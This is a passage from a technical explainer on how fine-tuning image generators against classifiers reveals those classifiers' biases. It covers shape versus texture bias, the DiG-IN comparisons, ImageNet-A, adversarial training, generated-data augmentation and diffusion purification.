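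Developers also tend to penalise changes in the denoising steps, because the probability of a finished picture is hard to compute. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), this controls the distribution of finished pictures only indirectly, since it also penalises changes that don't affect that distribution. When Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty on preference scores, they computed it only from the noise predicted at the last denoising step.

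The formula also leaves out how the optimizer changes the generator during tuning. The ideal distribution $p^*$ is the same whichever denoising steps receive the gradient, but an actual run may never reach it, so a gradient that passes only through the last few steps could still favour changes to the fur. Researchers could test this by tuning one generator with $K = 1$ and another with $K = 50$, then comparing them at equal average cat probability. If the $K = 50$ generator changed the mouse's shape more often, the published pattern would depend partly on the choice of gradient.

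### What Stable Diffusion treats as essential to a class

The example assumes that the generator rarely changes a mouse's shape but sometimes changes its texture. There is some evidence that Stable Diffusion does treat shape as more important than texture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers and gave them the cue-conflict test.

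To classify a picture with a diffusion model, they add noise to it and ask the model to reconstruct it from a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". They do the same for every other class. The model's answer is the class whose prompt gives the closest reconstruction, averaged over many amounts of noise:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\big[\,w_t\,\|x - \hat x_\theta(x_t, y_k, t)\|^2\,\big]$$

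Here $y_k$ is the prompt for class $k$, $\hat x_\theta$ is the reconstruction, and $w_t$ is the weight given to each noise level. The reconstruction error approximates how improbable the picture is for that prompt. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers compare latents instead of pixels.

Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% on the cue-conflict pictures. Google's diffusion model Imagen reached 99%, and Parti, which generates images piece by piece, reached 92%. People averaged 96%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 21%. Jaini and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that Clark and colleagues tuned. The DRaFT experiment therefore combined a generator that strongly favours shape with a classifier that strongly favours texture on the same test.

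The noise used in diffusion training may explain part of this. It hides fine patterns before it hides outlines, so a model that has to recognise objects in noisy pictures can't depend much on texture. Jaini and colleagues tested the idea by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise. Its shape bias rose to 57% on pictures without added noise and 78% on pictures with it, though the second figure is probably higher partly because the noise hides some of the texture in the test pictures. The noise-trained network's accuracy across 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures was only 43%, compared with 56% for the standard network.

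The 93% isn't a direct measurement of the generator prior, though. The test compares the probability of one picture under two prompts. In the mouse example, we need to compare two pictures under the same prompt. Let $a$ be a mouse shape with cat texture and $b$ a cat shape with mouse texture. By Bayes' rule, and without guidance,

$$\frac{p_0(a \mid \text{"mouse"})}{p_0(b \mid \text{"mouse"})} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(\text{"mouse"} \mid a)}{p(\text{"mouse"} \mid b)}$$

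A strong shape bias suggests that the last fraction is large, because the model treats the mouse-shaped animal as the better match for "mouse". The bias gives no information about $p(a)/p(b)$, which compares how often the model generates the two hybrids regardless of the prompt.

Classifier-free guidance makes the last fraction matter more, because a guidance weight of $w$ raises it to approximately the power $1 + w$. Clark and colleagues used a weight of 7.5 during both tuning and generation. If $a$ is twice as good a match for "mouse" as $b$ under the model, guidance turns this 2-to-1 ratio into about 360 to 1 ($2^{8.5}$). The exact figure isn't reliable, since guidance acts on noisy latents and only approximately has this effect on finished pictures. But even a moderate preference for shape could make cat-shaped mice very rare in the prior.

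The measured shape bias also depends on how researchers test the model. CLIP had a shape bias of 80% with one prompt per class and 57% with 80 prompts. The tests of Stable Diffusion used only one prompt per class. Jaini and colleagues also note that the reconstructions usually contain little texture, so the score may be insensitive to textures, such as fur, that the model would render in detail in a finished picture.

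Generating several thousand untuned pictures for "mouse", "bear" and "dog" and having people record each animal's shape and texture would measure this more directly. Very rare hybrids might not appear, but the count would at least show whether cat-like coats are already common.

### Changing only the classifier

A precise measurement of the prior isn't always necessary, because a comparison between classifiers can cancel it out. Researchers would tune two copies of the same generator with the same prompts, starting noises and settings, but reward one with classifier $f$ and the other with classifier $g$. If both reach their ideal distributions with the same $\beta$, the ratio of their odds is

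$$\frac{p^*_f(a)\,/\,p^*_f(b)}{p^*_g(a)\,/\,p^*_g(b)} = \left(\frac{p_f(\text{cat} \mid a)\,/\,p_f(\text{cat} \mid b)}{p_g(\text{cat} \mid a)\,/\,p_g(\text{cat} \mid b)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The prior has disappeared, because it multiplies the odds for both classifiers by the same factor.

Of the two invented classifiers, $f$ prefers texture and $g$ prefers shape. The generators tuned on them both make mostly cat-textured mice, so a figure with a few examples from each might look the same. But in 1,000 images, the generator tuned on $f$ makes about 4 mouse-textured cats, and the one tuned on $g$ makes about 54. The odds of a cat-textured mouse against a mouse-textured cat are 232 to 1 for $f$ and 14.5 to 1 for $g$. These odds differ by a factor of 16, as the formula predicts from the classifiers' opposite preferences ($4^2$).

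In real tuning runs, the generator's influence won't cancel out exactly. If a classifier is easy to fool, its generator gets high rewards sooner and may then move further from the prior in the same number of steps. Researchers should therefore compare the generators at several points in each run, including points where the average cat probabilities match.

For the mouse, a good second classifier would be the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs, which has a shape bias of 81%. If tuning images against it still produced cat-like fur on mouse shapes about as often, we could learn little from the fur about the first classifier's texture bias. If it changed the shape much more often, the difference would be evidence about the classifiers.

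### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein make this kind of comparison in *DiG-IN* (2023, presented at CVPR 2024). They freeze Stable Diffusion's weights and optimize its inputs separately for each picture. These inputs are the starting noise $z_T$, the text embedding and the empty-prompt embedding used for guidance. Both embeddings can change at each denoising step, which gives the optimizer more freedom than a single prompt would.

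The objective is the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for the same class $y$:

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the finished picture, and $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ are the text and empty-prompt embeddings at step $t$. The initial prompt is "a photograph of a" followed by the name of the class. Unlike in the mouse experiment, the class in the prompt is also the target class, so the search can find either that classifier $g$ fails to recognise a real member of the class or that $f$ accepts something that doesn't belong to it.

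Augustin and colleagues use DDIM with 25 denoising steps and backpropagate the gradient through all of them. This matters for shape because they note that the first steps largely determine an image's overall structure. They run 15 rounds of optimization with a step size 100 times larger for the text embeddings than for the starting noise, so most of the change probably comes through the text. To discourage hidden perturbations, they average the loss over 16 random crops with a little noise added to each.

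Augustin and colleagues compared two small vision transformers with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. They looked for pictures that the adversarially trained (robust) network recognised and the standard one didn't. The animals and plants in these pictures kept their shapes but lost most of their texture, and their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like.

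In one picture of a brown bear, the robust network's probability for the right class rose from 0.76 to 0.80, while the standard network's fell from 0.96 to 0.00. Across the eight examples shown, which also include cabbages, koalas and dugongs, the standard network's final probability was at most 0.06. This agrees with earlier findings that adversarially trained networks have a stronger shape bias.

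Augustin and colleagues also reversed the objective, looking for pictures that the standard network recognised and the robust one didn't. Starting from the same Stable Diffusion pictures, they got richer texture and substantial changes in shape. This is the most useful result for the mouse question because the generator, prompts and starting pictures were the same in both directions. They can't by themselves explain why shape was preserved in one direction and changed in the other, so the classifiers must be part of the reason.

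The evidence is still limited to example pictures. Augustin and colleagues judged the changes by eye and don't report how often shape survived in each direction. The objective also lowered the standard network's probability directly, so a faint perturbation could account for some of the drop despite the cropping and noise. Stable Diffusion may also influence what the disagreement looks like. It can presumably draw cartoons easily, so a cartoon bear is a convenient way to remove fur.

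Even so, this test is closer to Burgert and colleagues' test of feature reliance than to a cue-conflict test, because it removes texture instead of replacing it. The result suggests that the standard transformer needed texture in these pictures, but it doesn't show that a ResNet-50 would too.

### Errors that also appear in real photographs

Another comparison used zero-shot CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best matches the picture. The other classifier was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues looked for pictures that only CLIP assigned to the class, and found four systematic errors:

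| What the picture showed | CLIP's label |
|---|---|
| A waffle | Waffle iron |
| A stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge |
| A spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon |
| A bar against a background of outer space | Space bar |

CLIP seems to have matched parts of each class name rather than the meaning of the whole name. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer produced much the same errors, so the choice of comparison network mattered little.

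They then searched LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, for similar real pictures, and CLIP made the same mistakes on those. It gave one photograph of an arch bridge a 0.99 probability of being a "steel arch bridge", while ConvNeXt-B gave the same label 0.00. The searches for bridges and spoons returned many such cases, but few pictures matched "a bar in space". Some waffle pictures fooled ConvNeXt-B as well.

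The bridge error also appears in ImageNet's own test photographs, where CLIP labels 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge". Stable Diffusion helped to find the error, but the error isn't limited to generated images.

Augustin and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer in both directions. ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", and the transformer labelled them "red wine". Only ConvNeXt-B recognised the colourful shower curtains, and only the transformer recognised the grey ones.

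Their "tabby cat" example is relevant to whether a classifier recognises a cat by its eyes or its fur. Only the transformer recognised a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes. Only ConvNeXt-B gave high confidence to a more distant view in which the eyes weren't visible. Perhaps the transformer depends more on the eyes, but the two pictures also differ in distance and framing. Painting over the eyes in a single picture would be a better-controlled test.

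### Changes to an existing photograph

Augustin and colleagues use the same optimization to change a photograph until a classifier assigns it to another class. They call the result a visual counterfactual explanation, because it shows what would have to be different in the image to change the classifier's prediction. They first recover a starting noise from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the photograph, then replace the old class name in its caption with the new one. The optimizer raises the new class's probability, with a penalty for changing the background.

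Editing the prompt alone isn't always enough to make the classifier predict the new class. In one example, changing "Walker hound" to "redbone" (another breed of hound) produced a picture that the classifier gave a 0.00 probability of being a redbone. Optimization raised the probability to 0.99, so the classifier must have responded to something that the new prompt hadn't supplied. In a study, 30 participants judged that 81% of such pictures showed meaningful features of the new class and that 76% looked realistic.

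*DiG-IN* repeats this in its appendix with four classifiers on the same photographs, and the result can depend strongly on the classifier. This comes close to the controlled comparison that the mouse experiment needs. As in NatADiff, though, the prompt names the new class. The prompt can't explain the differences between the four results, but it makes any one of them harder to interpret.

In a related test on a ResNet-50, researchers changed the response of a single neuron, one of the 2,048 averaged values that feed the final layer, while protecting the main object. Lowering one such response removed the sand around a fiddler crab. In one photograph, the probability of "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04, although the crab had hardly changed. DRaFT doesn't protect the background, so a change there could also have contributed to the mouse being labelled "cat".

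### Other comparisons, and what they can miss

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to find pictures on which two networks disagree. The two classifiers steer each denoising step to make their class probabilities differ as much as possible. The purpose is to find pictures that different people perceive differently, not to identify whether the networks disagree because of texture or shape. The pictures could help with that question if researchers altered the fur or outline and measured each network's response.

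Showing the same pictures to several classifiers takes less computation than generating a new set for each. Jiang and colleagues compared a shape-trained ResNet with an ordinary one this way. But their pictures came from an attack on a third network, so they contain the changes that worked against that network. Generating a new set for each classifier can reveal features that only one of them responds to.

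Neither kind of comparison can find a classifier's error on images that the generator can't produce. *DiG-IN* describes a case where Stable Diffusion didn't associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel. Replacing the breed name in the caption produced a person, and the optimizer couldn't turn the result into the right dog. Similarly, if Stable Diffusion can't produce a convincing animal with a cat's shape and a mouse's fur, two generators tuned on different classifiers could look identical even though the classifiers would disagree about that animal. Repeating the comparison with a different base generator, or adding hand-made pictures of the missing hybrid, would help find such cases.

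## How serious is the weakness, and can training remove it?

Repeating Clark and colleagues' attack requires the classifier's weights, because the gradient has to pass through the whole network. An attacker could realistically have them if a company uses a public network such as ResNet-50 unchanged. Otherwise the attacker has to submit pictures and learn from the classifier's answers. AdvDiffEdit needed about 1,000 queries per picture, and a service could notice or limit that many queries. Alotaibi and Ahmed classify attacks along similar lines, by what the attacker knows, how many queries the attack takes and what access the target allows.

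An attacker who will accept any wrong label may not need to steer the image generator at all. The NatADiff results suggest that a ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly 30% of ordinary generated pictures. At that rate, ten unsteered pictures have a 97% chance of including at least one error ($1 - 0.7^{10}$), if the errors are independent. Getting a specific wrong label, such as "cat" for a bear, would presumably take far more attempts.

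The attacker also has to control the whole image. Upload forms allow this, so the clearest danger is probably to automatic filters. Someone could generate a picture of a banned item that people recognise but the filter misses. When the image comes from a camera, the attacker controls only an object in the scene, while the angle, lighting and background vary. A stop sign in an odd font might still fool the classifier, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel values probably wouldn't.

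A picture of a mouse that a classifier labels "cat" is more useful for testing what the classifier responds to than for an attack, since nobody gains much from the mistake. A test requires an error rate over many pictures and a comparison with ordinary errors, not just the one working picture that an attacker needs.

### Errors on ordinary photographs

ImageNet-A, the set of natural adversarial examples, offers such a comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They kept a photograph only if both networks got every crop wrong and gave the right class a probability of at most 15%. (The threshold applied to the right class, although *Rethinking Natural Adversarial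 Examples for Classification Models* says it applied to the wrong answer.) They also limited how often each confusion could appear, then made the final selection by hand.

The dragonfly images in ImageNet-A were chosen from 81,413 photographs. The two networks misclassified 8,925 of these (11%), and 80 ended up in the set. A ResNet-50's accuracy of about 2% on ImageNet-A therefore reflects the strict selection, not its accuracy on dragonflies in general. Still, 11% is a high error rate for photographs that nobody designed to fool a classifier, even if some were mislabeled on the website they came from.

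After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers may rely too heavily on colour and texture, citing the dragonflies as their example. A network confidently labelled one picture "banana", then labelled it correctly after they changed its colours. Backgrounds also caused errors, for example when networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

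If texture bias were the main cause, training on repainted photographs should help a lot. It raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 91.2% |

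These differences partly reflect how the images were selected, since any network that makes different errors from a ResNet-50 has an advantage. But selection can't explain the score in the last row. The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) classifies pictures the same way as CLIP, and its score is about the same as the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. It is also higher than the model's 85.2% on ordinary ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A has fewer and more distinct classes. The model has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.4 billion examples, which may have included some of the test photographs, since those photographs came from public websites.

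That score dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. Papers from 2026 still use ImageNet-A as a hard test, including *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*. All three describe its photographs as difficult for standard ImageNet models, the kind that Clark and colleagues attacked. The best current classifiers, however, have largely overcome this set of errors.

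### Why adversarial training may not help

The standard defence against pixel-level attacks is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst picture that an attacker could make from each photograph:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, an attack such as PGD looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss $L$. The training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's weights $w$ to lower the loss on the perturbed photograph.

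With a limit of 8/255, this training protects the network only in a small region around each photograph. Turning a grey coat ginger could easily shift some colour values by 50 levels, which is well outside that region. A picture generated from scratch may not be close to any training photograph, in which case the training does not directly constrain how the network labels it.

A larger limit wouldn't solve the problem. If every pixel could change by 100 levels, the attack could paint over the mouse, and the original label would no longer be right.

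Adversarial training makes hidden perturbations harder to find and tends to increase a network's shape bias, so it could still help indirectly. But NatADiff's targeted pictures fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 55% of the time. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 1.68% of the photographs correctly, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary one. The difference is only about 37 of the 7,500 photographs, so it's fair to conclude that the training didn't help.

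Training on the errors didn't help either. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% was below 2%. The errors are so varied that training on a few thousand examples did little to help the network classify the rest.

### Training on generated failures

A generator can supply far more examples, provided they keep the right label. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that alternates between generating pictures that are hard for a classifier and training the classifier on them. The goal is for a classifier trained only on one kind of picture, such as photographs, to work on other kinds, such as sketches and cartoons.

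The first step is to make 32 reference pictures of each class with a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model is first tuned through LoRA matrices of rank 4 to raise the Human Preference Score for the prompt "a photo of a [class]", with a penalty when pictures of the same class are too similar, as measured by a second network.

Next, they train the classifier on the original data, freeze it, and tune a new set of LoRA matrices against it. The loss has two terms:

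$$L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(z^a_t, t, c)\|^2\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_f(c \mid \tilde x)\big]$$

In the first term, $z^a_t$ is the latent of a reference picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $c$ is the picture's class, and $\phi$ stands for the new LoRA matrices. This term trains the generator to predict the noise, as in ordinary diffusion training. In the second term, $\tilde x$ is a new picture of class $c$, and the loss falls when the classifier $f$ gives that class a lower probability. Unlike in the mouse experiment, the wrong label can be any class other than $c$.

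The first term preserves the class, because a generator that starts to draw something else for "dog" should get worse at denoising the reference dogs. But Xu and colleagues point out that the term constrains the generator's weights and doesn't check each new picture, so individual pictures can still fail to show the intended class.

After ten tuning steps, they generate 16 pictures per class, label each with the class in its prompt, and train the classifier on these and the original data. They repeat the cycle eight times. At first the gradient passes through only the last denoising step, and the method adds one more after every 16 updates. In a run of 80 updates, the gradient therefore reaches only about five of the 50 denoising steps, which could favour changes in fine detail, as in DRaFT.

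The table shows average accuracy on kinds of pictures missing from the classifier's training data. PACS and OfficeHome test new styles, VLCS uses photographs from other collections, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of small photographs.

| Test | Ordinary training | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.6% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| OfficeHome | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.9% | 82.3% |

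These are large improvements on shifted pictures. In their main text, Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy on new pictures of the original kind, or on pixel-level attacks. They also don't report how often a newly tuned generator can fool the finished classifier, which would be the most relevant test here.

They do prove an upper limit on the classifier's average loss on a new kind of picture:

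$$R_{\text{new}} \le \sum_k \pi_k \sup_{P \in \mathcal{B}_k} R_k(P) + L_{\max}\sum_k \pi_k\,\rho_k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ among the new pictures, and $\mathcal{B}_k$ contains every distribution of class-$k$ pictures that the generator can produce while keeping its denoising loss below a set level. $R_k(P)$ is the classifier's average loss on pictures from $P$, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. The distance $\rho_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the new class-$k$ pictures are from the closest distribution in $\mathcal{B}_k$. If the generator can't make similar pictures, $\rho_k$ approaches 1 and the limit approaches or exceeds $L_{\max}$, so it guarantees nothing. Training on one generator's pictures therefore doesn't guarantee protection against errors that appear only on photographs or another generator's pictures.

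### Harder pictures, or just more of them?

Stable Diffusion was trained on many photographs, paintings and cartoons. A classifier trained only on sketches will improve if it also trains on generated photographs, even if nobody chose them to be difficult. Xu and colleagues tested this by setting $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the classifier's feedback and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

| Version | PACS | VLCS |
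|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 46.60% | 61.95% |
| No classifier feedback | 72.67% | 72.25% |
| No denoising penalty | 70.65% | 71.71% |
| Full method | 73.43% | 74.21% |

The feedback accounts for 0.76 of the 26.83 points gained on PACS, and for 1.96 of the 12.26 gained on VLCS. With feedback, the classifier trained on the Caltech part of VLCS improved by 8.7 points, while the classifiers trained on the other three parts changed by between −1.1 and +0.4. On PACS, two of the four classifiers did slightly worse with it. These figures are averages of three runs, and Xu and colleagues don't give the spread for these versions. They report a spread of about 2 to 3 points for their CIFAR-10-C results, so the 0.76-point improvement on PACS could be chance.

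The feedback also barely made the pictures harder for the classifier that guided the search, whose average cross-entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.79. Without the denoising penalty it rose to 0.93, but many of those pictures apparently no longer showed their class. When the feedback strength was raised to $\lambda = 0.5$, 250 times the usual value, the best accuracy on VLCS was 71.26%, lower than with no feedback.

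*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods of generating extra training pictures. It reimplements them with the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and mostly uses a ResNet-50 as the classifier. It leaves out methods that use the classifier's feedback, so the results show how much extra pictures can help by themselves, but they can't isolate the effect of choosing difficult ones. The simplest method adds noise to a real photograph and redraws it with a prompt naming its class. With 25 photographs per class from Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects and animals, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 67.2%, and the best method reached 76.1%.

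Plain augmentation also helped with shifted pictures. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 photographs for each of 345 classes and tested them on images in other styles. The best method raised accuracy on sketches from 2.3% to 24.9% and on clip art from 6.4% to 31.6%. The prompts named the target style, so the classifier trained on generated images meant to match the test. But the method used no feedback from the classifier, so a big gain on shifted pictures isn't evidence that adversarial selection works.

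Training on generated pictures can also lower accuracy. On a set of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, every method Li and colleagues tested reduced accuracy, from 41.9% to between 32.9% and 39.0%, because the generator often got the distinguishing details wrong. Using a newer generator didn't fix this. With five photographs per bird species, the best method reached 63.0% using Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 46.1% using version 3.5. The newer version's pictures looked better but lost subtle features of the plumage. Likewise, if the generator draws a breed's fur wrongly and the picture is still labelled as that breed, training on it teaches the classifier a mistake.

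Real photographs helped much more than generated ones. In one test, training on a fifth of the Caltech-101 data plus 20 generated pictures for every real one gave 49.6% accuracy, while training on the full set of real photographs alone gave 54.3%. Most of these experiments used small training sets. The ResNet-50 in the DRaFT experiment was presumably trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so extra pictures would probably help it less.

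To test whether training removes the weakness that Clark and colleagues found, researchers could retrain the classifier on ImageNet plus the study's "bear" and "dog" pictures, correctly labelled. As a control, they would retrain a second copy with the same number of pictures from an untuned generator instead. They would then tune a new generator against each copy and compare how strong the cat-like features had to be before the label changed. Testing only on the old pictures wouldn't be enough, because the classifier might just have learned to recognise that one generator's output.

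### Cleaning the picture first

Diffusion purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by adding noise up to some level $t$ and then denoising. If the diffusion model denoises well, the cleaned picture $\hat x$ is roughly a random draw from

$$p(\hat x \mid x_t) \propto p_0(\hat x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \alpha_t \hat x\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

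The exponential keeps the cleaned picture close to the noisy one, but less strongly as the noise increases. The factor $p_0$ is the diffusion model's prior. Once the noise is much stronger than a hidden perturbation, the exponential does little to preserve the perturbation and the prior doesn't favour it, so the model tends to replace it with ordinary detail.

Cat-like fur should be harder to remove. It visibly changes large areas of the picture, so more of it survives the noise, and diffusion models often generate similar fur. With enough noise, though, a model that rarely generates cat-furred mice might restore the mouse's normal coat. The outcome would then depend on which diffusion model cleans the image, and the tuned generator would probably preserve the fur best.

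Collins and colleagues' test of DiffPure against AutoAttack supports the prediction for hidden perturbations. To test the prediction for fur, researchers could purify the tuned and untuned mouse images at several noise levels and record the cat probability at each. If the probability collapsed while the fur still looked the same, a hidden perturbation probably caused the label. If it fell only when the fur visibly changed, the fur would be the better explanation.

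Purification is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can send the gradient back through the purifier's denoising steps as well as the classifier, much as DRaFT does through the sampler. Alotaibi and Ahmed list one version of this attack, which works through the purifier in segments, among the established techniques for attacking image classifiers.

### Vision-language classifiers

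A classifier such as CLIP can choose from any list of names, so researchers could give it the option "mouse", which ImageNet lacks. PAPT++ includes a partial test of CLIP on pictures made to be hard for another network. Xu and colleagues used it to check whether their PACS pictures still showed the right one of seven classes:

| Version | CLIP chose the prompt class |
|---|---|
| No classifier feedback | 93.1% |
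| Full method | 87.5% |
| No denoising penalty | 61.8% |

The pictures were tuned to fool a ResNet-18, and CLIP still classified most of them correctly. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which could mean that CLIP made more errors or that some pictures no longer showed their intended class. An automatic score for how well pictures match their prompts also fell, from 0.78 to −0.58, which suggests that changes in the pictures explain at least part of the drop. CLIP also isn't fully independent of the image generator, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret the prompt.

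Augustin and colleagues tested CLIP more directly in *DiG-IN*, but the errors they found, such as the "steel arch bridge" label, seem to come from the wording of the class names. A vision-language classifier may therefore not be fooled by cat-like fur and still have weaknesses that a ResNet-50 lacks. The ten papers on vision-language models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey mostly concern a different problem, jailbreaks, in which an image helps make a model produce text its developers tried to prevent.

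To run the test on the mouse, researchers could show CLIP the tuned and untuned pictures, with "mouse" and "cat" as the possible labels, and measure how much the probabilities change. If the probabilities hardly changed, researchers could tune the generator against CLIP itself and check whether the fur changes again.
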